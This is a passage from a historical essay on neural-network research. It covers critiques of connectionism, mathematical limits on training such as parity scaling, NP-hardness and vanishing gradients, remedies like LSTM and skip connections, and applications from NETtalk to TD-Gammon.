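Jones and Love oversimplify part of this history. They say that Minsky and Papert's criticism devastated the first wave, but two of the three main groups had already left the field. The timing of the second setback is also a problem for their account. Fodor and Pylyshyn open their paper by complaining that new conferences and books on connectionism were appearing almost daily, and the field kept growing after 1988. Jones and Love were writing to warn another group of modellers against the same mistake, and a story of boom and collapse suited that purpose. They describe a sequence of events but do not show that researchers gave up because of the criticism.

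Rogers and McClelland reject the idea that the models lacked theory. They describe PDP as a set of principles and commitments that apply across many areas of psychology. One principle, that many sources of information constrain each other at the same time, explains why people identify a letter more accurately in a word than by itself. This is puzzling if the mind must finish identifying letters before it considers words. The same principle applies to the sentence about the birdwatcher. Both men have built their careers on this approach, but the examples show that it did more than summarise individual simulations.

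The question was still open a decade after the boom. Goldsmith (1998), in an exchange about whether connectionist models are theories at all, noted that the critic Christopher Green was repeating many points from earlier debates. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a theory. PDP had principles that could explain known findings and suggest experiments, but it lacked general results about which tasks a network would learn and how much training it would need. Such results mattered less to psychologists, who could do good work without them, than to anyone deciding whether to invest in larger networks.

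### The Bayesian alternative

Jones and Love wanted to warn the Bayesian modellers. A guessing game that Joshua Tenenbaum used, with numbers from 1 to 100, shows the appeal of the Bayesian approach. People told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are random examples of a hidden category quickly guess powers of two. A Bayesian model compares possible categories. The range contains six powers of two, counting from 2, and fifty even numbers, so the chance of drawing 16 is 1/6 if the category is powers of two and 1/50 if it is even numbers. Four such draws, with repeats allowed, favour powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Even if the model initially assigned even numbers ten times the probability of powers of two, it would now strongly favour powers of two.

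The model learns from four examples, whereas the networks of the 1980s often needed hundreds of passes through their training sets. Its categories can have as much symbolic structure as the modeller likes, so systematicity poses no problem, and it still represents degrees of belief. Its weakness is that the modeller has to list the possible categories and assign each a starting probability. Rothschild (2026) notes in *The New Associationism* that cognitive scientists usually specify these possibilities with the tools of symbolic AI, while connectionist models need no such list. Jones and Love complained that many Bayesian modellers, like the connectionists before them, had shown off a powerful method without committing to claims about how the mind works.

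Bayesian models of the mind became popular too late to explain why machine-learning researchers lost interest in networks in the 1990s.

### What deep learning says about the old dispute

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks the opponents of connectionism favoured the wrong approach. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed connectionist learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", and he argues that modern AI has shown how powerful such modelling can be. Systems that recognise images, play games and write text all learn by gradually correcting errors. Rothschild thinks their success undermines the argument that such learning is too limited to produce human abilities. He calls his conclusion modest, because the successes also depend on designs that earlier theorists of association never imagined, and because today's systems train on far more data than any person encounters. He leaves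 it to experiments to decide whether people learn in a similar way, and accepts that how well networks capture systematic thought is still debatable.

Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, are much less willing to treat the new successes as support for the old theory. They divide the movement at about 2010. In their account, earlier connectionists built models to find out what their ideas about the mind implied, and McClelland warned that a good fit to the data never proves a model true. Many later researchers aim for prediction and consider a system understood once a network predicts its behaviour. If Guest and Martin are right, a network that writes well has met an engineering standard, but psychologists still have to show that it explains how people write.

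Rothschild has the better case against the claim that networks were incapable of such things. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus argued partly from what networks could not do, and working systems are evidence against that part of their argument. Guest and Martin's distinction matters for the further claim that people work the same way. A system can produce the right sentences by a method no brain uses, just as Pinker and Prince's rule-based sketch could produce children's errors without showing that children follow it.

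Russin and colleagues say that these arguments led many people to dismiss neural networks as models of human thought. As late as 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote, in a passage Rothschild quotes, that connectionism had succeeded mostly in pattern recognition and that there were principled reasons to expect nothing beyond that. Students who believed this would have had little reason to take up network research, and some probably chose other work as a result, though there is no way to know how many.

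It is harder to show that the arguments slowed the work itself. Smolensky developed the tensor product in the middle of the dispute, and Hadley's tests gave connectionists a definite target. Jones and Love themselves credit the critics with directing researchers to hard problems such as structured representation, which they say was productive in the long run. The argument from systematicity gave engineers no reason to stop building networks to read handwriting, because that task did not require understanding sentences such as "Mary loves John."

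## Mathematical and experimental limits on training

Engineers who wanted larger networks had a more practical worry about how much computation training would take. In 1986 researchers began to measure how quickly this grew with the size of the task. Others proved theorems about the hardest cases, or worked out why networks with many layers or long memories learned poorly.

### The cost of a larger network

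David Plaut, Steven Nowlan and Hinton wrote in a 1986 technical report that the main drawback of backpropagation was how it scaled with the size of the task and the network. One difficulty is that a learning rate that suits one weight may be far too large for another. Suppose the error is *E* = ½(100*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are two weights. If the learning rate is above 0.02, each step overshoots the best value of *a*, which is 0, by more than the last, and the error grows. At 0.01, *a* reaches 0 in one step, but *b* shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

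A partial remedy, called momentum, adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the current one. With a fraction of 0.9, steps that keep going in the same direction can grow to ten times their normal size. Plaut and his colleagues also found that units with many inputs need a smaller learning rate, because changing all their weights at once has a larger effect on their total input.

In a 1987 review, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton estimated how training time grows with the size of a network. One forward and backward pass takes time proportional to the number of weights. A larger network can store more, so a task that uses its full capacity needs proportionally more examples. In his experience, the number of weight updates also grew in proportion to the number of weights. Training time on an ordinary computer therefore grew as the cube of the number of weights, though he warned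 that this depended on the task. A network with ten times as many weights would need a thousand times as much computing. If computers became ten times faster every five years or so, a laboratory would have to wait about fifteen years before it could train the larger network as quickly as the smaller one.

This was a limit of equipment and method. The estimate also looks too pessimistic for today's largest networks, which process most of their training text only once. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best way to use a larger computing budget is to increase weights and text in equal proportion, so the computation needed for training grows roughly as the square of the number of weights.

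### Parity and the symmetry network

Results were much worse for parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs is on. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) trained networks with twice as many hidden units as inputs until every possible pattern gave an output within 0.1 of the right answer. Training times varied so widely that the researchers used 10,000 runs for each setting with up to five inputs. They also searched for the best learning rate, momentum and starting weights for each network size, but not fully for the larger networks, where a full search wasn't possible.

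| Inputs | Average number of presentations | Passes through all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

The last two rows are accurate only to within about 50 per cent. Each extra input necessarily doubles the number of patterns in this experiment, but it also roughly doubles the number of passes, so the number of presentations grows roughly fourfold. At this rate, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about five more inputs. A faster variant of backpropagation called quickprop later cut the passes for eight inputs to about 170, but the number still roughly doubled with each extra input.

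Tesauro and Janssens concluded that earlier hopes of learning arbitrarily complicated functions had been too optimistic. They acknowledged that perfect performance is a severe requirement and that eight inputs are too few for a firm extrapolation. They had also chosen parity because it is an extreme case, in which knowing all but one of the inputs gives no information about the answer. In most practical problems, part of the input helps, as when a few strokes of a handwritten 7 make an 8 less likely.

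In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ahmad and Tesauro studied an easier task, in which networks had to tell whether most of their inputs were on. The number of examples needed for a given level of accuracy grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. Parity also becomes easy for a system that reads the inputs one at a time, since it only has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. The exponential growth therefore applies to learning parity in this way and does not establish how networks will scale on speech or images.

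Minsky and Papert made a similar objection to the mirror-symmetry network from the *Nature* paper in an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. The network's weights, in the ratio 1:2:4, have to keep doubling for longer patterns. With 20 inputs, the largest weight would be 512 times the smallest, and with 64 inputs about two billion times, so this elegant solution would be useless for large problems.

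They were right about that solution, but the task has another. A network can use two hidden units for each mirror-image pair, one that comes on if only the left input is on and one that comes on if only the right input is. The output unit then comes on only if all the hidden units are off. Twenty inputs need only twenty hidden units, and no weight has to grow with the length of the pattern. The experiment with six inputs could not show whether training would find this design.

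In an essay published the same year, Papert asked whether it was more impressive that a network had learned exclusive-or at all or that it had needed 2,232 presentations to do so. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the number. This was reasonable, and the parity experiments were a start on such a theory. But his own examples, like those of the connectionists, were small problems chosen because mathematicians could analyse them.

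### Proofs that training can be hard

An experiment with one algorithm cannot rule out that a better algorithm would be fast. Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that training networks is NP-complete in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, if the answer is yes, a computer can quickly check a solution that shows it. Training belongs to NP because a computer can check a set of weights by running the network on the examples. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. After decades of trying, nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

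Judd asked whether any weights would make a given network produce the right output for every training example. This problem is NP-complete, even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. However, his hard cases used networks with irregular connections, and he found some wide, shallow networks that a computer can train quickly.

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest showed that even simple, regular networks can be hard to train. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, all of them threshold units. Training it is at least as hard as a puzzle already known to be NP-complete, in which items must be divided between two teams so that no listed group ends up entirely on one team. Their small example has three items, and the listed groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Putting item 2 on one team and items 1 and 3 on the other solves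 it.

To turn the puzzle into a training set, they gave the network one input for each item. The output should be on when no input is on, off for each single item, and on for each listed group:

| Inputs on | Correct output |
|---|---|
| None | On |
| 1 | Off |
| 2 | Off |
| 3 | Off |
| 1 and 2 | On |
| 2 and 3 | On |

Suppose the output is on only when both hidden units are on. For each single item, at least one hidden unit must be off, and that unit determines the item's team. If the first hidden unit is on when there is no input, its threshold must be below zero. If it is off for item 1 alone and for item 2 alone, both items' weights are at or below this negative threshold. The sum of the weights is lower still, so the unit is also off for items 1 and 2 together. But if the two items form a listed group, the output should be on for the pair, so they cannot be on the same team. Any weights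 that fit the examples therefore solve the puzzle, and any solution to the puzzle gives weights that fit the examples. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples to rule out other ways of using the output unit.

If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as is widely believed, the proof shows that every training algorithm will be slow on some training sets, but not how often such sets occur. Practical training sets come from sources like handwriting and aren't designed to encode difficult puzzles. Engineers also rarely need weights that fit every example perfectly. Even for a single threshold unit, finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is hard in the worst case, but people have used such classifiers successfully for decades.

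The theorem also assumes that the network is fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or input encoding might make the same problem easy. They considered a version of their network whose output unit computes exclusive-or. A perceptron can fit any examples that this version can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. For 100 inputs, this adds 4,950 products, and fast methods exist for finding the weights. A perceptron that receives two inputs and their product can compute the exclusive-or of the two inputs with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5.

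Their proof did not cover smooth units, but later proofs extended the result to several kinds of continuous unit. In 2021, Abrahamsen showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and so is probably harder than anything in NP. Engineers were already training networks with billions of weights by then, so this hardness evidently didn't prevent useful training.

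### Why error signals vanish

A network with many layers presents a different difficulty, because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope at every step back. In a chain with one unit in each layer, going back *q* layers multiplies the signal by

*w*₁σ′(net₁) × *w*₂σ′(net₂) × … × *w*_qσ′(net_q)

The logistic function's slope never exceeds 0.25, so passing the error signal back through eight layers with weights near 1 multiplies it by at most about 0.25⁸, or 0.000015. Training therefore corrects the early weights almost not at all, even though the later layers depend on what the early ones compute.

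Larger weights can make the error signal shrink even more, because they push units onto the flat parts of their curves. Suppose a unit has no bias and receives an activation of 0.5. With a weight of 1, its total is 0.5 and its slope is 0.235, so the signal shrinks to 0.235 of its size. With a weight of 8, its total is 4 and its slope is 0.018, so the signal shrinks to 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14, of its size. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it enlarges the corrections to near and distant layers by the same factor.

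The same problem affects networks that process sequences. Running Elman's network for twenty words is equivalent to running a twenty-layer network in which every layer has the same weights. In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Hochreiter (1991) investigated why such networks had trouble learning to remember distant inputs. One of his examples was a vehicle that gets an error signal only when it reaches a dead end in a maze, long after the wrong turn. Some runs took up to a week on the Sun workstations he used, and he could not make all the comparisons he wanted.

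In a layer with several units, the signal can return along many paths, and their contributions add up. Hochreiter showed in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that the total still shrinks toward zero if the weights are small. In a network of *n* logistic units whose largest weight is *w*, the signal after *q* steps is at most *n*(*nw*/4)^*q* times its original size. With ten units and no weight above 0.2, the signal after twenty steps is at most about 0.00001 times its original size.

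*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) studied a single unit that feeds its activation back to itself and has to remember one bit. The unit's activation runs from −1 to 1, and if its weight to itself is above 1, it has two stable states, one positive and one negative. The first three inputs should push it into one of these states, where it should stay while random noise arrives. When the sequence was long, training failed from most starting conditions, even on this small task.

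A stable state resists noise because it pulls nearby values toward itself. With a weight of 1.25, for example, the stable states are at about ±0.71, and each step shrinks a small disturbance to 0.62 of its size. After twenty steps, 0.00007 of it remains. This protects the memory but also shrinks the gradient, which measures how much a small early change affects the later state. A stronger weight protects the memory better and makes the gradient vanish faster. Bengio and colleagues proved that in any system that stores information in stable states of this kind, either the gradients vanish exponentially or noise can erase what is stored.

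If the factors are greater than 1, the signal can instead grow until training becomes unstable. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) addresses these exploding gradients by shrinking any gradient that exceeds a fixed size. This is simple, but it cannot restore a signal that has vanished.

### Long short-term memory

In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, or LSTM, a network that avoids the conflict by storing information in a different way. Each memory cell keeps a number that carries over unchanged unless the network adds something to it:

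*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the stored number and *g*ₜ is the candidate for storage. The input gate *i*ₜ, a unit with a value between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate is added. The slope of *c*ₜ with respect to *c*ₜ₋₁ along this direct connection is 1, so an error signal can travel back through a thousand steps and keep its size.

Such a cell has no stable state to protect it from noise, and adding up all the inputs would soon spoil its contents. If the input gate is near 1 when the important symbol arrives and near 0 afterwards, the cell stores the symbol and later inputs barely change it. An output gate controls when the stored number affects the rest of the network. Training sets the weights of both gates, so the network learns when to store something and when to use it.

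Hochreiter compared methods on a task with only two training sequences, which differed in their first and last symbols. To predict the last symbol, a network had to remember the first. The methods included backpropagation through time, the unrolled method described above; real-time recurrent learning, which calculates the same gradients while the sequence runs; and Schmidhuber's earlier sequence chunker, which compresses the predictable parts of a sequence.

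| Method | Delay in steps | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 22–78% | 254,000–1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | None succeeded in 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | None succeeded in 5,000,000 |
| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

LSTM also solved a less predictable task with a delay of 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences. Its inventors chose the tests, which were very simple, and Hochreiter acknowledged that trying random weights could also work well on simple tasks with few weights. The comparison is still unusually clear evidence that the design of recurrent networks held them back. At a delay of 100 steps, the network that failed had 10,404 weights and the LSTM had 10,504, and both were trained on the same task.

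### Training deep networks

Researchers later found several ways to keep signals at a usable strength in networks with many layers, including choosing better starting weights. If a unit has *m* inputs of similar size, and its weights are random with an average of zero and a variance of 1/*m*, its total varies about as much as each input does. With 100 inputs, a weight variance of 0.001 would shrink the signal's variance about tenfold at each layer, and a weight variance of 0.1 would increase it tenfold. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule that balances the forward signal against the backward one.

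Another remedy was to replace the S-shaped curve with the rectified unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is on, which removes the repeated factor of 0.25 or less. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that a small image network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Since rectified units output 0 for about half of their inputs, the starting variance of the weights should be about 2/*m*. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a 30-layer network learned with this correction but made no progress with the older rule.

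Later that year, Kaiming He and his colleagues introduced skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving *y* = *x* + *F*(*x*). The slope is 1 + *F*′(*x*), so part of the signal passes back unchanged, much as it does through an LSTM cell. Without skip connections, their 56-layer network had a higher error than their 20-layer one, even on the training images. With them, they trained a network of 152 layers. They suspected that something other than vanishing gradients had caused the 56-layer network's higher error, because they already used a method that kept the signals at a healthy size.

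Most of these remedies required little computing and could in principle have come much earlier. Fukushima used rectified units in 1969, and in 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock used layer-skipping connections to separate two interlocking spirals. But researchers had less reason to look for such remedies when they rarely had the computing power to train a deep network and one hidden layer was often enough for the small tasks of the time.

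### Small samples and large networks

A network that trains successfully may still do badly on new cases. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat analysed this problem in 1992, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They imagined training the same kind of network on many different samples of the same size. For any test case, the average squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

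(average prediction − correct value)² + variance of the predictions

The first part is the squared bias, which is large if the network is too rigid to represent the correct function. The second is the variance, which is large if the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the sample. Suppose the correct value is 0.6. A flexible network trained separately on three samples predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These predictions average 0.6, so the network has no bias, but its average squared error is 0.06. A more rigid network predicts 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, which are all too low, but its average squared error is only about 0.024.

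Geman and his colleagues expected larger networks to have less bias and more variance. For difficult problems such as vision, they thought a network flexible enough to represent the answer would need an impossibly large training set. They therefore argued that designers had to build important properties into the network, and that the feedforward networks of the time were inadequate for hard perceptual problems whatever hardware they ran on.

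The formula is a mathematical identity, but the expectation that variance keeps rising with network size turned out to be wrong. Peter Bartlett had already shown in 1996 that a network can generalise well with many more weights than training examples if the weights stay small. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could memorise random labels, yet generalised well when the labels were correct. Brady Neal and colleagues reported in 2018 that variance could fall as networks became wider.

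In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how a network's error on new cases changes as the network grows. The error first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts, and peaks when the network has barely enough weights to fit every training example. Beyond that point it often falls again. A network at the peak has few ways to fit the examples, and its fitted curve may have to bend sharply to pass through the noisy ones. A much larger network can fit them in many ways, and gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find a fairly smooth fit.

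Geman and his colleagues were right about small samples and partly right about design. The shared weights of image-recognition networks, for example, are the kind of built-in knowledge they recommended. But they mistakenly treated the behaviour of small networks on small samples as a limit on what better hardware could achieve.

### Which limits slowed progress

If progress is measured by performance on tasks, the most likely causes of a plateau are the amount of computation training required and the vanishing gradient, because both directly restricted what people could train. Before LSTM, researchers could not reliably teach a recurrent network to connect events even ten steps apart, which ruled out many uses in language. Training computation grew with the cube of network size, so a laboratory with a promising small network could not simply build one a hundred times larger.

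The hardness proofs and Minsky and Papert's epilogue gave people reasons to doubt that networks would scale, but they did not make any particular network harder to train. The work on bias and variance had a more practical effect because it gave specialists a respectable reason to prefer small networks or other methods. That was often the right choice, since many of them had only a few thousand examples.

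The vanishing gradient alone does not explain the plateau. In 1997, using the computers of the day, LSTM removed much of the problem for sequences, but recurrent networks did not dominate speech recognition or translation until the 2010s.

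## Applications and comparisons with rival methods

Networks did much better on English spelling and handwriting, which contain many overlapping clues, than on parity. Researchers could also run other methods on the same data, and these comparisons are the best evidence on whether the specialists who left networks in the 1990s did so because other methods worked better.

### NETtalk

The most famous early application was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987). It received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, and then the text moved along by one letter. The other six letters provided context, which is often needed because the same English letter can have different sounds, as *a* does in *gave* and *have*.

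Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one outputs represented features of a speech sound, such as whether the speaker makes it with the lips, and the other five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The network had 18,629 weights, counting thresholds. A program picked the phoneme, or distinct speech sound, whose code was closest to the output, and the commercial synthesiser DECtalk could then speak the result.

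The first training text was 1,024 words of a young child's informal speech. At first the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it seemed to babble. After ten passes through the text, listeners could understand it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary.

| Network and training | Test | Phonemes correct |
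|---|---|---|
| 80 hidden units, child's speech | The same words | 95% |
| 80 hidden units, child's speech | 439 new words from the same child | 78% |
| No hidden units, 1,000 common words | The same words | 82% |
| 120 hidden units, 1,000 common words | The same words | 98% |
| 120 hidden units, 1,000 common words | Whole dictionary of 20,012 words | 77% |
| 120 hidden units, five more passes through the dictionary | The same dictionary | 90% |

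The 90 per cent in the last row measures performance on words the network had practised, not generalisation. It is also less impressive beside the third row, where a network without hidden units, which the perceptron's learning rule could have trained, got 82 per cent of the phonemes in its training words right. Backpropagation added the remaining correct phonemes, including most of the difficult exceptions.

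Sejnowski and Rosenberg pointed out that the standard network's weights needed only about 80,000 bits of storage, against nearly two million for the dictionary. But the network, unlike the dictionary, did not give the right answer for every word. They also wrote that NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read. Computing power partly determined the design. They chose a seven-letter window because they could train a network of that size in a few days, although an eleven-letter window worked better.

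### A controlled comparison with decision trees

Phoneme scores overstate how well a machine reads words, because one wrong sound makes the whole word wrong. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995) calculated that if each of the 26 outputs for a letter is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all 26 are right for 77 per cent of letters, and a seven-letter word is entirely right only 16 per cent of the time.

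Researchers compared backpropagation with ID3, Ross Quinlan's method for building decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the next letter is *h*. ID3 chooses the question whose answer gives the most information about the correct output, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each group until all the examples in a group have the same output. The researchers built a separate tree for each of the 26 outputs.

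Dietterich and colleagues trained the network and ID3 on the same 1,000 words from NETtalk's dictionary and tested both on the same 1,000 new ones. The network pronounced 13.6 per cent of the new words entirely correctly, including stress, compared with 9.6 per cent for ID3. Four more random selections of words gave similar gaps. They then tested three explanations for the gap.

One possible explanation for the difference between the methods was that ID3 had fitted its training words too closely. Three standard ways of simplifying its trees failed to improve its score, which counts against this. Another was that the network gained from having all 26 outputs share the same hidden units. The researchers tried 26 separate networks, but could train them to the same accuracy only when they cut the training set to 50 words. The separate networks then did slightly worse on new letters, so sharing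 was useful. But their mistakes were even less like ID3's than the shared network's were, so sharing could not account for the difference.

The third explanation was that the network had captured statistical information that ID3 discarded. ID3's trees output only 0 or 1, while a network's outputs can also take any value in between. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the last step, which turns 26 outputs into a sound. In one version, the program could choose only combinations of sound and stress that had occurred in the training words, and it broke ties by choosing the more common combination. In another, it also looked up how common groups of letters were pronounced in the training words.

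| How the program chose the sound | ID3, words correct | Backpropagation, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Closest permissible combination | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Closest combination observed in training | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Common letter groups looked up as blocks | 17.2% | 18.5% |

The gaps in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledged that extra information would probably help the weaker method more in any case, but the results are still good evidence that backpropagation's advantage here came from simple frequencies. They recommended ID3 for tasks of this kind because it was much quicker and easier to use.

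Their further work on ID3 produced a much larger improvement. With a fifteen-letter window, better output codes and some added knowledge about speech sounds, ID3 pronounced 40.6 per cent of the new words correctly after training on 1,000 words, and 64.8 per cent after training on 19,003. Part of the gain may come from this version's simpler scoring of stress. Even so, the surrounding design seems to have mattered far more than the choice between a network and a tree, which made a difference of about four percentage points. Human judges preferred the resulting system to DECtalk's own letter-to-sound rules. The researchers could not try the equivalent network because it would have needed too much computing, so nobody learned whether it would have gained as much from the larger dictionary.

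Dietterich and colleagues expected a fairly small network to be enough in the experiment, but the best of the sizes they tried had 160 hidden units, and training it past its best point did little harm. Many specialists at the time would have expected such a network to generalise badly from 1,000 words.

### Reading zip codes

At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun and his colleagues worked on recognizing handwritten digits from American mail. The laboratory's earlier system, described in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988), combined a neural network with classical image processing and had hand-designed first stages. The system in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used backpropagation to learn those stages too.

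The data came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal contractors had already solved the hard problem of finding the zip codes and separating the digits. A program then shrank each digit to a 16 × 16 grid of grey values. The researchers used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing.

The main idea was to build some knowledge of images into the connections. Each unit in the first hidden layer received a patch of only 5 × 5 pixels. The layer had twelve "feature maps" of 64 units each. All 64 units in a map used the same 25 weights on different patches, so a map that learned to detect a horizontal stroke could detect one anywhere in the image. The second hidden layer combined patches from eight of these maps in the same way, on a coarser grid, because a stroke's approximate position is enough to recognise a digit. Two ordinary layers followed,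 the last with one unit for each digit. Such networks are now called convolutional networks.

| Layer | Units | Connections | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output layer | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Because many connections shared weights, the network's 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 adjustable values. Training took 23 passes and three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread ten of the training digits (0.14 per cent) and 102 of the test digits (5.0 per cent). A post office would rather have a machine reject doubtful digits than misread them, so LeCun and colleagues also measured rejection rates. The network had to reject 12.1 per cent of the test digits to get only 1 per cent of the rest wrong. This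 figure is a little optimistic because they set the rejection threshold using the same test digits.

They also trained an ordinary network with 40 hidden units, each connected to every pixel. It had 10,690 adjustable values, slightly more than the convolutional network, but it misread 8.1 per cent of the test digits and had to reject 19.4 per cent to reach the same standard. This is strong evidence for the convolutional design, though the comparison wasn't perfectly even because the convolutional network had six times as many connections and so needed about six times as much calculation per pass.

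LeCun and his colleagues noted that training had gone far better than experience with small artificial problems had suggested, and they credited the redundancy of real data and the constraints on the weights. This is a fair answer to the parity experiments, which had neither. Most of the remaining errors came from digits that the contractors' software had separated badly, so a better network could have removed only some of them. In the same year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported that another version, trained on printed digits as well, had to reject only about 9 per cent of zip-code digits.

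Andrej Karpathy, who later rebuilt the digit-reading network with modern software, thinks it may be the first practical use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation. In *Deep Neural Nets*, he also remarks on how modern the paper reads. ALVINN, described below, may be earlier, but unlike the digit reader, it never became a product.

### From digits to cheques

A bank cheque is harder to read than a zip code because the amount can have any number of digits and they often touch. Separating the digits before reading them doesn't work well, since it may not be clear where a 4 ends until one knows it is a 4. The Bell Laboratories group therefore had its program try many cuts. A convolutional network scored the piece between each pair of cuts, and the program searched for the sequence of pieces with the best total score. The researchers trained the whole system to get complete amounts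 right, so they could also use errors in the final amount to correct the network that read single characters.

LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described the system in 1998. On 646 business cheques with printed amounts, it read 82 per cent correctly, got 1 per cent wrong and rejected 17 per cent. An earlier system had read 68 per cent correctly with the same error rate. Even a machine that read half the cheques at that error rate could save banks money, so both systems were good enough to sell. NCR began installing the new one in banks in 1996. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that by the late 1990s it was reading over 10 per cent of all cheques in the United States.

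Commercial success did not lead other researchers to adopt the method, because the result was hard to reproduce. The system had taken years of specialised work on segmentation, training and software, and few laboratories had a supply of scanned cheques.

### Driving

ALVINN, a backpropagation network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction to travel (Pomerleau, 1988). Pomerleau trained it on images of simulated roads, and it could then follow real roads, though only under certain conditions.

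Later versions learned from a human driver while the van was moving. A good driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the network would have seen few examples of how to get back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways by computer and calculated the steering that would correct the shift. With such examples the van learned to drive on several kinds of road, at first at up to 20 miles per hour and eventually at motorway speeds. The network was tiny, with 960 inputs, four hidden units, 30 outputs and 3,994 weights, according to *ALVINN*, Waibel's lecture on the project.

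Pomerleau's next system, RALPH, steered by a simple geometric method instead of a neural network. It tried several possible curvatures for the road ahead and kept the one that best straightened the lane markings in the image. In 1995 RALPH steered for about 98 per cent of a roughly 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. ALVINN had shown that a network could learn to follow a road from examples, but it had to learn each new type of road, and RALPH's method was good enough on ordinary highways.

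### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro, who had measured how slowly networks learn parity, had much more success with backgammon at IBM. His program Neurogammon learned from moves chosen by experts and won a computer tournament in 1989. TD-Gammon, which followed in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon's network received a position and estimated the probability of winning. To choose a move, the program tried every legal one and took the position with the best estimate. No expert supplied the correct estimates. Training instead used the difference between successive estimates, a method called temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, each weight *w* changes by

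Δ*w* = ε(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ) ∂*V*ₜ/∂*w*

where *V*ₜ is the estimate at one turn and *V*ₜ₊₁ the estimate at the next. Suppose the network gives a position a 60 per cent chance of winning, and after the next turn the estimate falls to 52 per cent. The rule lowers the earlier estimate slightly. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of *V*ₜ₊₁, and over many games its influence spreads back to earlier positions. Backpropagation supplies the derivative.

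A version of TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, with 80 hidden units played 1.5 million games against itself, then lost a 40-game match to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Strong players changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. The best versions received the raw board plus features that Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon. A network given only the raw board did about as well as Neurogammon, an impressive result for a program that learned without expert examples.

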